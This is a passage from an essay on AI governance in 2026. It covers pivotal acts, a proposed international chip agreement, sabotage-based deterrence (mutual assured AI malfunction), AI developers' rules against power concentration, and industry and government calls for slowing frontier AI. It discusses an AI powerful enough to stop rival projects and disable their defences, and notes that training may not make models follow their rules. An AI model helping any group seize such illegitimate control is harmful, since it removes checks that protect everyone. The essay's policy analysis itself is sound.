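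Another weakness is that the agreement lets owners keep their existing chips, so a country that withdrew could start a large training run quickly. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories as well, the authors think rebuilding might take a country a decade or more. They chose the milder version so that people could go on using today's AI. Oddly, the GPU example reappears here as a policy option, with officials removing the chips by agreement.

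Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that countries would never agree to monitoring strong enough to work, and nothing has yet disproved him. MIRI says the political will doesn't exist and proposes starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and then Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang argue that rival states already face something like the nuclear standoff. They call this AI standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, they expect others to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

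A unilateral pivotal act would look much like a bid for world domination. To perform one, a country or company needs an AI that can stop everybody else's projects, and such an AI could probably disable their defences too. Other states can't verify that the owner wants only to prevent extinction. Even if they believed it, they would have no guarantee about the next government or chief executive. They therefore have good reason to interfere early, and the project's leaders, knowing this, have less reason to begin.

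How much less depends on what they think they would gain. Let $G$ be the gain if the bid succeeds, $L$ the loss if rivals wreck it, and $s$ the chance that they do. Deterrence works when

$$s > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50 percent chance of sabotage is enough to deter an attempt. If the leaders think controlling the future is worth ten times what they could lose, the chance has to be above 91 percent. People convinced everyone will die unless they act would be very hard to deter, and they are also the most likely to attempt a pivotal act.

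The threat also works only if rivals notice the project in time and can reach it. A large data centre is easy to see from space, but a project would be harder to spot if a discovery made AGI possible on much less hardware. Even then, the threat doesn't end the acute risk period. It holds ambitious projects back only while everyone keeps watching, and a false alarm could start a war. The three authors would combine the threat with measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and efforts to make each country stronger in its own right. Their plan leaves the power to shut projects down with states, as Critch would prefer, but keeps much of the fear he wanted to avoid.

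Otto Barten's *We should think about the pivotal act again* (August 2025) tries to revise the idea of a pivotal act. Barten complains that the GPU example neglects people and power structures. The standoff between states supports this complaint, because whoever melted the chips would still face governments that now feared them. An act that changed what those governments would permit might have longer-lasting effects, but it would need their cooperation or an AI able to override them.

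### What developers tell their own AIs

A company that wanted to perform a pivotal act would also need its AI to cooperate. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its AI to behave and includes a short list of things Claude must never do. One of them is to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks it to.

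Whether a pivotal act counts as an illegitimate seizure of power depends on how legitimacy is defined. Under the constitution, it depends on whether people gain power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether that power remains subject to checks, and whether they act openly. A secret project to melt the world's GPUs would do badly on all three criteria, while a treaty ratified by elected governments would do well. Uploading researchers to work on alignment isn't obviously a seizure of power, though what they decide to do with their results could be.

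In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came near to building AGI first. This is close to the reverse of a forcible shutdown. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also rules out using them for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

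Such rules make a unilateral act by these companies less likely, but they are weak guarantees. A company can rewrite its own rules, and training may not make an AI follow them. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline models for general use but leaves out some specialised ones, so it might not cover an AI built for one pivotal task.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Critch hoped that people inside AI companies would show outsiders what was coming and ask for help. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies did roughly that in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not call for a slowdown.

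In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the three steps he proposed. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At the end of the month, the laboratories signed an accord at the White House to police themselves.

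The accord is voluntary, and nothing binding had followed by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence outright, but Congress hasn't passed it.

The United States and China have also been talking. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they would hold a first meeting by November. Before the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and share ways of testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved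 in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to rule out anything like MIRI's agreement for now.

The United States issued one binding rule that month, but it restricts remote access to certain advanced chips and servers and does not concern a common pace. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China objected to the rule and that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control.

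On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, asking Congress for compulsory rules. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or release of dangerous models, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Unlike MIRI, he prefers limits based on what a model can do to limits on computation, but Diario TI points out that he gives no values for the capability limits. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the plan as an attempt to write rules that large companies can afford but start-ups can't.

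If new generations of AI otherwise arrived every six months, a 90-day wait would stretch the interval to about nine months. In Yudkowsky's deck-of-cards analogy, dealing more slowly changes nothing unless someone improves the deck in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the view of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the choices of developers and societies change the odds. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work. Six weeks is a very small delay by the standards of this debate, and no law requires other companies to match it.
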